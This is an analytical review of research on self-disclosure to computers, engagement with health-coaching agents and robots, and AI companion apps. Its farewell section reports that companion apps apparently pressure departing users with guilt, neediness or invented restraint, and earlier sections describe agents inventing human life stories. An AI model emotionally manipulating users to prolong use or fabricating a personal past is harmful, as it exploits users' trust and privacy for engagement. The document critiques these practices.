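Self-disclosure means revealing personal information about oneself. A companion gets most of its information about a user this way, and that information makes both flattery and advertising more effective. The early researchers mostly wanted to increase self-disclosure because they were designing medical interviews, and patients hide things. A patient who conceals suicidal thoughts may get no help, and a blood donor who conceals a risk may infect someone else. If people found it easier to tell a machine such things, that seemed a clear benefit.

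People might disclose personal information to a machine for four reasons. They may be alone in the room. They may also believe that nobody is watching from elsewhere, such as through a camera. The machine may create rapport, the feeling of ease and connection that comes from talking to a good listener. Or it may reveal something about itself, so that people feel obliged to do the same.

Someone using a companion app alone in bed can be sure that nobody else is in the room, but will find it much harder to know whether anybody will ever read the conversation.

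### Computer forms

Weisband and Kiesler's *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (1996) combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared a computer with a human interviewer or a paper form. On average, people disclosed about a third of a standard deviation more to the computer. Without six studies that had unusual results, the difference was 0.21 standard deviations.

The computer's advantage over face-to-face interviews (0.62) was much larger than its advantage over paper forms (0.20). Paper forms have no interviewer either, so most of the advantage over an interview probably came from removing the interviewer. The effect was also larger for sensitive subjects, such as mental health or crime (0.35), than for other subjects (0.16), as we would expect if people worried about what an interviewer would think of them.

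Weisband and Kiesler discuss the suggestion that people disclosed more to a computer than on paper because computers gave them an illusion of privacy, as if their answers would "disappear" into the machine. Another possible reason is that early programs often didn't let people change an answer, so the programs may have kept some admissions that people would have crossed out on paper.

The effect shrank over the years, though not steadily. It was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982, 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and lower still after that. People may have been learning that computers keep what they type, although knowing how a machine works doesn't seem to make people careful with it. The effect was no smaller among students, who probably knew more about computers than other adults did, and an earlier study had found that computer scientists disclosed even more than other people.

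These findings measure how much people admitted. Researchers usually treat an extra admission as a more honest answer, and it often will be, but the analysis can't show that the admissions were true.

### The SimSensei experiment

People filling in a computer form are usually alone and also seem to be unobserved, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues separated the two conditions in *It's Only a Computer*, using the virtual human interviewer SimSensei. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, and each talked aloud to the same virtual human, alone in a room. She began with easy questions, such as where they were from, then asked about possible symptoms, such as trouble sleeping, and finished with more cheerful topics, such as what they were proudest of. She offered everyone much the same rapport by nodding, asking follow-up questions and saying things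 like "I'm sorry to hear that".

The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told the others that she was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. In each group, a hidden operator actually controlled her for some people and software controlled her for the rest, so some participants in both groups were misled about whether a person was listening.

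Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire about how much they had feared the interviewer's disapproval, which the researchers used as a measure of fear of self-disclosure. Another questionnaire measured impression management, the tendency to give implausibly virtuous answers to look good. Participants who believed the interviewer was automatic reported less fear (an average of 16.5, compared with 18.6) and scored lower on impression management (56.3, compared with 59.8). Whether software or a human operator actually controlled the interviewer made no detectable difference to either score. It affected only how usable people found the system, probably because the software made more mistakes than the operators.

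Some participants volunteered the same explanation. One who had heard about the people in the other room said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Another, who thought the interviewer was automatic, shared a lot of personal things because "a human being would be judgmental."

The evidence is weaker than the design suggests. The main exclusions left only 154 of the 239 people, 77 with each belief. The researchers dropped 21 people because the operator had found out which story those people had heard, and 64 because they contradicted the story when asked who controlled the interviewer. Nine software failures and some incomplete questionnaires reduced the numbers further, and the published statistics correspond to 145 people for impression management and 134 for fear.

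Dropping people who didn't believe the story is reasonable in a study of belief, but it undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Someone who keeps believing that a colleague is watching, even while the interviewer makes clumsy mistakes, may have been more nervous about observers to begin with. The groups could then differ in fear even if the story had no effect.

The effect was also modest. Gratch and colleagues report a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and test statistic imply about 0.39. The result for impression management is at the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

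The comparison was also odd. The alternative to a computer was an unseen stranger who spoke through a puppet, not a therapist. Many people would find that unpleasant even if they were happy to confide in a person they could see. This may be why the result seems to conflict with the experiment Dolan described, in which people revealed more to a chatbot they believed was human. In that experiment, the supposed human was their conversation partner rather than someone watching from next door.

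### Soldiers and an anonymous form

American service members returning from a deployment fill in a health questionnaire that becomes part of their military record. Many fear that they will lose a job or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In one earlier study, those who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues asked whether rapport matters as well as anonymity, and so whether service members would report more symptoms to a friendly virtual interviewer than on an anonymous form.

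The first study, in 2013, involved 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. The equipment failed for five of them. The other 24 answered questions about three core symptoms of PTSD on the official form, on an anonymised computer version, and in conversation with the virtual human. The second study, with a larger group of serving and former members of the military, compared only the anonymised form and the virtual human.

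| Average number of symptoms reported, out of three | Official form | Anonymised form | Virtual interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 24 people | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Second study, all 126 people | Not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Second study, 64 people with milder symptoms | Not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Second study, 62 people with more severe symptoms | Not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

In the first study, the 24 people reported 19 symptoms in all to the interviewer, compared with eight on the anonymised form and six on the official one. But the questions were different. The forms asked yes-or-no questions about symptoms in the past month connected with an experience that was "frightening, horrible, or upsetting". The interviewer asked people to describe times when they had felt "jumpy or easily startled", and most people can probably think of one. Two coders then decided whether each spoken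 answer counted as a yes.

The second study also used the interviewer's wording on the form, and most of the difference disappeared. The remaining difference, 0.16 symptoms, was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Lucas and colleagues did find a clear difference among the half of the group that scored lower on a separate PTSD questionnaire. They suggest that some of these people had been hiding their symptoms on questionnaires and that the interviewer could detect them. That is possible, and it would be valuable in a clinic. But people who reported almost no symptoms on a form can hardly report fewer in the interview, so even careless answers would tend to raise their average.

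Everyone also completed the anonymised form before meeting the interviewer, so the form may have started them thinking about their symptoms. Even when the questions were worded identically, people could only click "yes" or "no" on the form, whereas they could tell the interviewer a story. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge both problems, yet they conclude that rapport increases disclosure beyond the effect of anonymity. Their studies didn't isolate the effect of rapport, and a better comparison would have been the same interviewer asking the same questions without the nods and sympathy.

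Lucas and colleagues cite a 2014 report in which people gave a virtual interviewer more personal details if they believed it was automated. This evidence is a little stronger than the SimSensei questionnaires, which recorded only how people felt about disclosing.

### A computer that confides first

People who tell each other secrets usually take turns, and Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that they did the same with a computer. They confided more readily when the computer offered information about itself and when its questions became intimate gradually. Bickmore and Picard cited this work when they warned about marketing.

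Moon was writing for marketing researchers, who could use the technique that worried Bickmore and Picard to learn about customers.

When people take turns disclosing personal information, they also gain some protection, because each knows something the other would rather keep quiet and both have a reason to be discreet. A computer has no secrets of its own and risks nothing by disclosing, so the exchange doesn't give the user this protection.

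Computers in 2000 had little they could truthfully disclose about themselves. An LLM companion can invent a confession, such as an unhappy childhood or a fear of being abandoned, to match whatever the user has just said. Exerbot's invented friend was an early example. The relationship-seeking models in Kirk and colleagues' trial also made personal claims, but they became funnier and more emotional too, so we can't tell from the trial how much the claims contributed.

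REA's software had to calculate when it was safe to move from the weather to money, but someone who talks to the same companion every evening will probably move gradually to more intimate subjects without the software planning it.

### Embarrassing facts and crude talk

Some experiments have found that people disclose less to a more human-like machine, which suggests that rapport does not always encourage disclosure. Weisband and Kiesler describe a study by Sproull and colleagues in which people answered a computer counsellor's questions. Some saw a talking face, while others read and typed text. People revealed less to the face and liked it less. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on people's interactions with AI, describes a later study in which people disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when its interface had a visual cue, especially if the chatbot also had an introverted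 personality.

Other results point the other way, including the two experiments in Loveys and colleagues' review in which lifelike movements increased disclosure.

A likely explanation is that a face makes the listener seem warmer, which encourages people to talk, but also reminds them of someone who could disapprove. That reminder should matter more when the facts are embarrassing. A face on a screen still seems to inhibit people less than a person in the room. In an unpublished study by Kiesler and two colleagues, a small picture of the interviewer did not inhibit people the way the interviewer's presence did.

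The balance may also change as people get to know an agent. Gratch and colleagues cite a dissertation by Vardoulakis, who found that patients using a virtual human described themselves more flatteringly over time, while those using a text-based system did so less. This is only one dissertation, but the result makes sense, since someone who has grown fond of Laura may not want to tell her that they skipped their walk. If the pattern holds for companions, people may admit more of what they are ashamed of to a text-only companion than to one with a face.

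People also use the freedom to be crude. Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam analysed logs of conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot on the public web in the 2000s, and found a good deal of abuse and explicit sexual talk. People were polite to computers in the laboratory studies, but they knew that a researcher would see what they did. Jabberwacky's users had little reason to think about who might read the logs. The logs can't show whether a user was sincere, joking or trying to break the program.

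Insulting a chatbot isn't self-disclosure in the ordinary sense, because the user isn't trying to tell it anything personal. A record of the conversation can still be revealing if it is attached to the user's name.

### How a clinical benefit becomes a privacy risk

In the SimSensei experiment, people's fear depended on who they believed was listening, not on who actually was. A clinic can therefore reassure patients by telling them truthfully that a program is asking the questions. But a false belief reassured people as well as a true one. Some participants relaxed because they thought no human could hear them, while an operator heard every word. They presumably learned about the operator when the researchers debriefed them, but Gratch and colleagues do not report asking how they felt about what they had said, which would have been useful to know.

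The belief that nobody is watching can also be true during the conversation but misleading about what happens later. Lucas and colleagues told the soldiers that nobody would observe them during the interview and that the video would stay within the research team. Both statements were accurate, but coders later went through the recorded answers. The soldiers had given written consent, a university ethics board had approved the study, and its purpose was to help people with PTSD get treatment. Under those conditions, getting people to be less guarded seems justified.

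Outside those conditions, being guarded may be useful. Soldiers who left symptoms off the official form had an understandable reason, since the army could use their answers in decisions about their careers. With a friendlier interviewer, that danger would remain, but people would be less likely to think about it.

A person confiding in a commercial companion is in a similar position. Probably nobody is reading the conversation as it happens, so it feels private. But the company may store it, and employees, a court, a future owner or a thief might read it later. The company might also use it to train models or to work out what the user would buy. The user can't tell whether any of this will happen from how private the conversation feels.

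In 1996, Weisband and Kiesler warned that if people let down their guard with computers, the world had found "an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information". They expected therapists, marketers and website developers to be drawn to it. They also mention six assistants at the William Morris talent agency who lost their jobs after candid emails about their bosses went to an administrator by mistake. The assistants meant to write to another person, and it is probably even easier to forget about other readers when the recipient is a program.

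People over-disclose when they reveal more than they would if they knew who keeps the information and what is done with it. Two people can type the same confession about drinking and only one has over-disclosed, because the other knows it will be stored and doesn't mind. Researchers therefore can't measure over-disclosure by counting confessions. They would have to tell people what happened to their information and then ask whether they would still have shared it.

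The early studies mostly measured how willing people were to disclose, or how much they disclosed, usually in a single session. They rarely followed up to find out whether anyone regretted it or came to harm. Gratch and colleagues gave their questionnaires immediately after the interview and collected no data on trust or privacy. The older research supports the claim that people speak more freely when they feel unobserved, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they later regret it.

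Weisband and Kiesler thought that consent forms might need stronger warnings, but doubted that new wording would be enough, partly because people get used to warnings. Legally required reminders that a chatbot isn't human may even make people less cautious, if the SimSensei result carries over to companions. A notice about who can read the conversation, and for how long, would address over-disclosure more directly.

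### What Character.AI users confided

The best evidence on disclosure to today's companions comes from users of Character.AI, where people chat with characters created by themselves or other users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the service for more than a month. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. An earlier draft had 244 donors, and this number still appears in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an account by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

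Companionship was the main reason for using chatbots for 11.8% of survey respondents, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they used most. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions. Romantic or intimate roleplay appeared in 68%. Illicit or taboo scenarios, which Zhang and colleagues call risky and dark roleplay, appeared in 30.7%.

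One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Among conversations with a high level of disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use.

A language model sorted the conversations behind these percentages. Human annotators mostly agreed with its decisions, but on a roleplaying service it may be impossible to tell whether a confession is the user's own or their character's. The donors also chose which conversations to share and may well have held back the ones they found most embarrassing, in which case the figures for sensitive subjects are too low.

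Zhang and colleagues asked people how comfortable they were sharing personal thoughts and feelings with chatbots. Among those who used chatbots mainly for companionship, people who were more willing to disclose reported lower well-being. Among everyone else, the association was slightly positive but barely significant. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.002).

The result, however, depended on how Zhang and colleagues identified companionship users. The difference was clear when they counted only the 11.8% (about 133 people) who chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. It was much smaller and no longer significant when they used people's descriptions of their chatbots, which put about half the sample in the companionship group.

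Stanford HAI reports that confiding in chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) is more cautious. The study by Zhang and colleagues can't establish either claim, as they acknowledge, because it measured disclosure and well-being at the same time. People who feel terrible have more to confide, and some turn to a chatbot because of how they feel.

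Another possible explanation is that a lack of close relationships could both make people more willing to disclose to chatbots and lower their well-being. In the study, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to disclose to chatbots and reported lower well-being. The analysis linking disclosure to well-being controlled for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the service, but not for how many people they could confide in.

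The well-being score makes this harder to interpret. Three of its six questions asked about loneliness, social support and belonging. Someone who uses a companion because they are lonely will therefore score lower, whatever they tell it.

Confiding may even have kept some of these people from feeling worse. A survey can't rule this out, but an experiment might if researchers randomly encouraged some companion users to talk about personal matters and others to stick to lighter subjects, then followed both groups for several months.

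*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness appeared to lead people to chatbots for company, and using them this way appeared to make people lonelier later. The study concerns companionship in general, so it doesn't show what effect confiding in a chatbot has.

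Zhang and colleagues' study is much stronger evidence about privacy. It shows that people tell a commercial service about suicidal thoughts, drug use and childhood trauma. The study was possible only because the service had kept the conversations, which donors could download as ordinary data files. Some chats dated from as early as November 2022, more than two years before the study ended. The researchers stored their copies on secure university servers and paraphrased every example before publishing it, but these precautions applied only to those copies.

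## What kept people coming back, and whether it helped them

Someone who has told a companion about their childhood, their drinking and their divorce would have to tell it all again if they switched to another. Psychologists who study couples count such confidences as investments in a relationship. Designers of relational agents borrowed this theory in the 2000s because users kept losing interest. A health coach can't help someone who has stopped talking to it, so designers saw greater engagement as a step towards better health. Several studies increased engagement, but users' habits and health did not improve with it.

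### Why people stay

*The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011) traces the investment model to a drive across the United States in the summer of 1976, when Caryl Rusbult's travelling companion asked her why people stick with their partners. Rusbult, then a graduate student in psychology, spent much of Arizona and New Mexico explaining what attracts people to each other. At the Texas border, her companion asked the question again.

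The model predicts that people are most committed to a relationship when they are satisfied with it, have invested a lot in it and have poor alternatives. Commitment means intending to stay in the relationship, feeling attached to it and seeing it as long-term. Satisfaction depends on how the relationship's rewards compare with its costs. Investments are what a person would lose if the relationship ended, such as time, secrets, shared friends and possessions. Alternatives are other ways to meet the same needs, whether with a different partner, with friends or alone.

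This explains how someone can stay in a relationship that makes them miserable. In a study of women at a domestic violence shelter, investments and alternatives were strongly related to whether the women stayed committed and went back to their partners. Satisfaction was only weakly related to these outcomes, or not significantly related at all.

The shelter study describes an extreme case. *Commitment in relationships* (Tran, Judge and Kashima, 2019) combined 202 samples totaling 50,427 people. Commitment correlated with satisfaction at 0.65, with investments at 0.53 and with the quality of alternatives at −0.43, so committed people usually do like their relationships. The correlations don't show what causes what. Rusbult and colleagues point out that committed people disparage tempting alternatives, so seeing alternatives as poor can be a result of commitment as well as a cause.

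Bickmore, Schulman and Yin drew four suggestions from the model: a designer could make an agent more rewarding, make it less trouble to use, get people to put more into it, or make the alternatives seem worse. The first two are ordinary good design, but the last two can keep people using something they no longer enjoy. The alternatives to an exercise coach might be a gym or a leaflet, but the alternatives to a companion are other people, and a companion that lowered a user's opinion of their friends would become harder to leave.

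Bickmore also tried a more direct approach with an agent that encouraged people with schizophrenia to take their medication. It treated daily conversation as a habit to build, like taking the pills. From the first day it told people why regular use mattered, showed them charts of how often they had talked to it, and ended each conversation by getting them to commit to a time for the next. Twenty people talked to it on about 66% of the available days over a month. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much the persuasion contributed.

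### When the novelty wears off

FitTrack's scripts gave Laura some variety, but most users still found her repetitive, which surprised the designers. *Issues in Designing Agents for Long Term Behavior Change* (Bickmore, Schulman and Sidner, 2009) reports that this repetition made many users less motivated to follow her advice. One user had at first been eager to do whatever she asked "because I thought that every response was a new response".

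Bickmore's 2008 slides, *Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, quote other users. One could almost predict Laura's lines after six or seven days. Another, about two weeks in, had started checking email between her lines. A third wished that Laura "could just change her clothes sometimes".

Other health agents also had trouble keeping users. In one study reviewed in *Interactive Conversational Agents to Improve Dietary Behaviors for Health Promotion* (2025), people logged in a median of six times in a year. The decline was gentler in a study covered by *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), where weekly adherence fell from 77% to 69% over four weeks.

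Interest can also recover. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* describes a study that placed 70 robots with users for up to six months. People's opinions of the robot fell at first and rose later, perhaps because people tend to like what is familiar. Few studies last long enough to detect a recovery. *Long-term interactions with social robots*, a review of 120 studies published between 2003 and 2023, counted a study as long-term if the same people met the robot in more than three sessions across three consecutive days, a threshold that Laura's bored users had well exceeded.

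### An experiment with variety

To study how people become bored with an agent over months of conversation, Bickmore, Schulman and Yin recruited adults aged 55 and over to talk daily at home with Karen, an animated exercise counsellor. Participants could stay for up to four years. They wore pedometers and received a dollar for each day on which they completed a conversation. The researchers contacted anyone who had missed five days, tried again after 10 and 12, and dropped people who missed 14 in a row.

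The first experiment tested two versions of Karen with 24 people. The fixed version used the same words whenever the same situation came up, so anyone who met their goal heard "Congratulations. Looks like mission accomplished on the exercise." every time. The varied version chose at random from five orders of topics, several wordings of each line and five background scenes. Participants used one version for about 100 days on average, and the 18 who remained then switched to the other for another 126 days.

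People were more likely to talk to the varied Karen than to the fixed version on any given day, and more likely to give the top rating for wanting to continue. But they walked an estimated 848 fewer steps a day with the varied version. The pedometers stored up to six weeks of steps, so data lost through skipped conversations probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

The figure of 848 comes from a statistical model that also let the gap between the versions change over time. In such a model, the number would normally describe the gap at the start, which then narrowed because walking declined faster with the fixed wording. Even with the varied version, daily step counts fell by about 14 each day, or roughly 1,700 over 126 days, which is twice the original gap. The experiment is therefore good evidence that variety didn't get these people walking more, but weaker evidence that it would keep them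 walking less in the long run.

Variety did not clearly stop people from dropping out, either. When Bickmore presented early results, two people had dropped out of the fixed version and none from the varied one. By the end of the first period, three had dropped out of each, although fewer people had started with the varied version.

### A coach with a life story

One of Laura's users had wished that "she could imitate a real person's life" instead of talking about being limited to a box. In the second experiment, Karen told half of the 26 participants stories about a human past that she presented as her own. She told the others almost the same stories about a friend who was also an exercise counsellor. Participants took part for about 29 days on average.

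Participants who heard the stories in the first person enjoyed them more than those who heard them told about a friend, and were more likely to talk to Karen on any given day. They did not say they looked forward to the conversations more, though average ratings were 4.2 out of 5, which left little room for a difference. They also walked significantly less than the other group.

After their first conversation with Karen, an animated character with a human childhood, people rated her dishonesty at only 1.7 out of 5, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Many researchers had expected users to feel deceived by such a character. Bickmore, Schulman and Yin concluded that people will accept a fictional story if it would be plausible for a human.

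The comparison can't fully support that conclusion. The friend was as invented as the childhood, so both groups heard fiction. A group that heard no stories, or heard a truthful account of what Karen was, would have been a better test of whether the life story seemed dishonest. It would also have shown whether stories increase use at all, because the experiment compared only two ways of telling them. Thirteen people in each group are also too few to show that the two versions seemed equally honest.

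### Why more conversation went with less walking

The researchers offered several explanations. Hearing the same phrase after every success might build a stronger habit, but a habit should last, and walking declined faster with the fixed wording. Exercise coaching might also work less well in larger doses, because people who have had their daily talk about walking may feel that they have done something about it. The experiments can't test this because the researchers randomly assigned the style of conversation, not its frequency.

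The third explanation is that people took the coach less seriously when she was more entertaining. This fits both experiments best, since a coach who tells good stories about her own life may seem more like company than like someone to obey. But nobody asked participants how seriously they took her.

The results could also be due to chance. The experiments produced thousands of daily records, but from only a few dozen people, and recording each person for many days reveals little about how other people would behave. The second experiment doesn't fully replicate the first, because 15 of its 26 participants had already been talking to Karen, and some had probably taken part in both experiments.

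Participants earned the same dollar a day with either version, so the payment can't by itself explain why they used one more than the other. But the use measured in the experiment included some conversations people had for the money. One participant who was tired of the fixed Karen wrote that "it's almost like I want to click the answers quickly". Without the dollar and the reminders, this person might have stopped altogether. Variety could therefore have a larger effect on unpaid use than the experiment suggests, though people would almost certainly use the system less overall.

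A study of eight people using a handheld computer found a similar split, though possibly for an unrelated reason. They tried two versions of an exercise agent for four days each. One detected walking automatically, and the other relied on users to report it. People felt closer to the automatic version but walked less with it. Bickmore blamed the sensor, which users did not trust to detect a brisk walk.

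*Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change* (2012), an independent review, also describes the studies of variety and storytelling as finding better engagement but worse behaviour. These studies are too small to establish that engagement makes people exercise less. But they show that designers can't assume engagement brings benefit, because the researchers measured both and found that they moved in opposite directions.

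### The robot that people kept using

Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal at the MIT Media Lab had more success getting people to persist. They built Autom, a weight-loss coach with a robotic head, moving eyes and a touch screen, which sat on a kitchen counter. Once or twice a day it made small talk, asked what the person had eaten and how much they had exercised, and offered advice.

Autom also monitored its relationship with each user by asking two questions a day from a short version of the working alliance questionnaire. From the ninth day, it compared the last four days' answers with those from the four days before. If the answers had worsened by more than a small margin, the robot switched to a "repair" mode and talked about the relationship itself. Laura had grown friendlier on a schedule, whereas Autom could respond when a particular user's attitude towards it worsened.

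In *Robots at Home*, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) compared the robot with a touch-screen computer and a paper log. They assigned 15 people to each and asked them to record their diet and exercise every day for four weeks, with the option of continuing for two more.

| | Robot | Computer | Paper log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days of use | 50.6 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Average body weight lost | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

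People with the robot kept going nearly twice as long as those with paper and about 40% longer than those with the computer. They also reported a stronger working alliance. The robot group averaged 50.6 days, longer than the six-week study, because some people carried on until the researchers collected the robot. That average may therefore depend partly on how soon the researchers came.

The published statistics for days of use correspond to 33 people, although 45 enrolled. If people who gave up early were more likely to be missing, the averages describe the keener participants. The trial also can't show that the robotic body made the difference. The computer ran the same software but had no voice, face or eyes, so a talking character on a screen might have done as well as the robot.

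Weight loss was almost identical in the three groups. One person with the robot gained 10 pounds, and without that person the robot group's average loss rises to 3.2%, which is still not significantly different. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this, because they expected anyone who joined such a study to lose some weight at first, and persistence to matter only later, when most dieters regain what they have lost. This is reasonable, because an extra three weeks of tracking can't help people until they have done it.

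But the trial didn't follow people long enough to find out. *Designing for long-term human-robot interaction and application to weight loss* (Kidd, 2008) nevertheless calls longer tracking and a closer relationship "indicators of longer-term success". Tracking has some support as an indicator, since people who keep weight off tend to have changed their eating and exercise. The support for a closer relationship is weaker, because in the earlier FitTrack study, people's fondness for Laura didn't lead them to exercise more.

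Engagement with Autom was at least closely related to its purpose, because each conversation included recording food and exercise, which may itself help people lose weight. *Predicting Outcomes from Engagement With Specific Components of an Internet-Based Physical Activity* (2019) analysed an exercise programme and found that more visits to the monitoring pages were associated with better results at six months, while more visits to the discussion forum were associated with worse results. Measuring only total time on the website would have hidden this difference.

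More use sometimes goes with more benefit. In *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (2024), a randomised trial, people who talked to the agent on more days reported larger gains in well-being. The researchers thought participation had caused the gains. However, people who felt worse at the start also used the agent more, and such people tend to improve whatever they do. Participants chose how much to use the agent, so the random assignment can't show whether more use caused the larger gains.

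### When the conversation never has to repeat

A language model can produce new lines indefinitely, so users won't be able to predict them word for word after a week. In the investment model, this variety adds to a companion's rewards, but the other factors change too. A companion takes little effort to use at any hour, and at two in the morning most of the people a user could talk to instead are asleep. Past conversations become an investment because the companion remembers them. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that responsive replies, memory of past interactions and the impression of a distinct personality together make a relationship with an AI feel reciprocal.

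A companion can vary every sentence and still lose people's interest because its attitudes are predictable. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly models lost much of their advantage in engagement within a month. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that companion apps lose customers at a high rate, even though people's sessions can be as long as those on gaming platforms. So language models have probably weakened the old limit on use without removing it.

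One benefit of that limit was that Laura's users drifted away when she bored them, without having to decide that she was bad for them. Users who never get bored have to notice for themselves when a companion is taking up too much of their lives. Namvarpour and colleagues cite a way to distinguish frequent use from problematic use, based on whether the person has lost control, suffers harm or gives up activities they value. By those criteria, an hour a day might be harmless for one person and a problem for another who used to spend it with friends.

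### Goodbyes that keep people talking

A company that is losing users has a reason to act at the moment they leave. Some chatbot users say goodbye first, which gives the company a signal that other software lacks. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell.

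They then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. For each app they held 200 short conversations, with GPT-4o writing the user's side, and ended each with a line such as "It's time for me to head out." Two of the researchers judged the replies. On average, 37% of replies from five of the apps used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did.

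No real user was leaving, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". The apps' replies were real and came after only four exchanges, so the pressure didn't depend on a long relationship. It is less clear who was responsible. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators wanted a possessive boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues say the behaviour could also come from developers' instructions or from training, and that they don't know whether designers are aware of it. Flourish let people leave without pressure, so a companion app can do this, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the app's purpose is the reason.

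To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

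| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the app test | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going," while grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
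| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, was rare, and the experiments didn't include it. The ordinary goodbye was worded more coolly in the later experiment.

Every manipulative reply kept people longer. The abstract reports an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", a figure that is so large because people hardly ever wrote anything after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective reply kept them for less than a minute and a half longer. People were also saying goodbye because the study required it. Someone with a real reason to leave might be harder to delay, while someone deeply attached to a companion might be easier.

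In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of "one more thing" raised curiosity, but expected enjoyment was about 57 out of 100 with or without it, so enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The more forceful replies seem to have worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back.

Many others were simply being polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative goodbye, and 43% of the replies were polite. Three-quarters of the people who sent these replies repeated that they were leaving. One who had just been told they were not allowed to go offered to reconnect "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Despite the doubts about the old politeness experiment with desktop computers, some people are clearly polite to a language model, and a companion can use that politeness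 to keep them talking longer.

Bickmore had found a milder version of the trade-off between immediate and lasting engagement. In his studies of software that interrupted office workers to make them rest their wrists, people complied more at the time when the interruptions were less polite, but they were less willing to keep using the software. People who read replies in which Jessie was needy or tried to restrain the user were likewise much more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it.

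By contrast, the promise of one more thing did not make people significantly more likely to want to leave the app, criticise it or hold the company liable, even though it kept them longest. Bickmore, Schulman and Yin had suggested a similar device for Karen's stories, a cliffhanger that withheld the ending until the next conversation. Karen's listener could go for a walk in the meantime, whereas the companion's hint works by keeping the user from leaving. A company that judged its app by time spent and complaints received would see no reason to remove the hint.

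## Attachment and the end of the service

The company behind a companion app can permanently end a user's relationship with it by closing the service, or by changing the model so much that users no longer recognise the character they knew. Some users grieve when this happens, and the usual explanation is that they had become attached to the companion. In everyday speech, that may only mean they miss it. Psychologists define attachment more specifically, and few studies of companions, old or new, have checked whether users' feelings fit that definition.

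### What attachment means

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between small children and the adults who look after them, and other researchers later applied it to adult couples. The theory has four criteria for attachment. A girl who is attached to her father tries to stay near him (seeking closeness). When a dog frightens her, she runs to him and calms down (safe haven). She explores the playground more boldly while he is sitting on the bench (secure base), and she gets upset if he leaves (distress at separation).

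*Human-AI attachment*, an article on how people form intimate relationships with AI, describes a disagreement over how strictly to apply these criteria to machines. Some researchers want to keep the classic definition, under which a person is attached to an AI if they turn to it when upset, consistently get comfort or a sense of safety from it, and suffer when separated from it. They don't require the AI to receive anything in return, because under the original theory a child can be attached to a parent without looking after them.

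The early trials were not designed to test for attachment in this sense, but some produced evidence that comes close to meeting one of the criteria.

| Criterion | Closest evidence from the early agents | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | How often people talked to Laura or Karen | They had agreed to talk every day, and Karen's users earned a dollar each time |
| Safe haven | Reactions to Klein's sympathetic computer, and to Louise after the mental arithmetic | One session with a stranger, after an annoyance that the researchers had caused |
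| Secure base | None | Nobody tested whether people became bolder because the agent was there |
| Distress at separation | The farewell to Laura and the pleas to leave her running | Nobody measured distress after she had gone |

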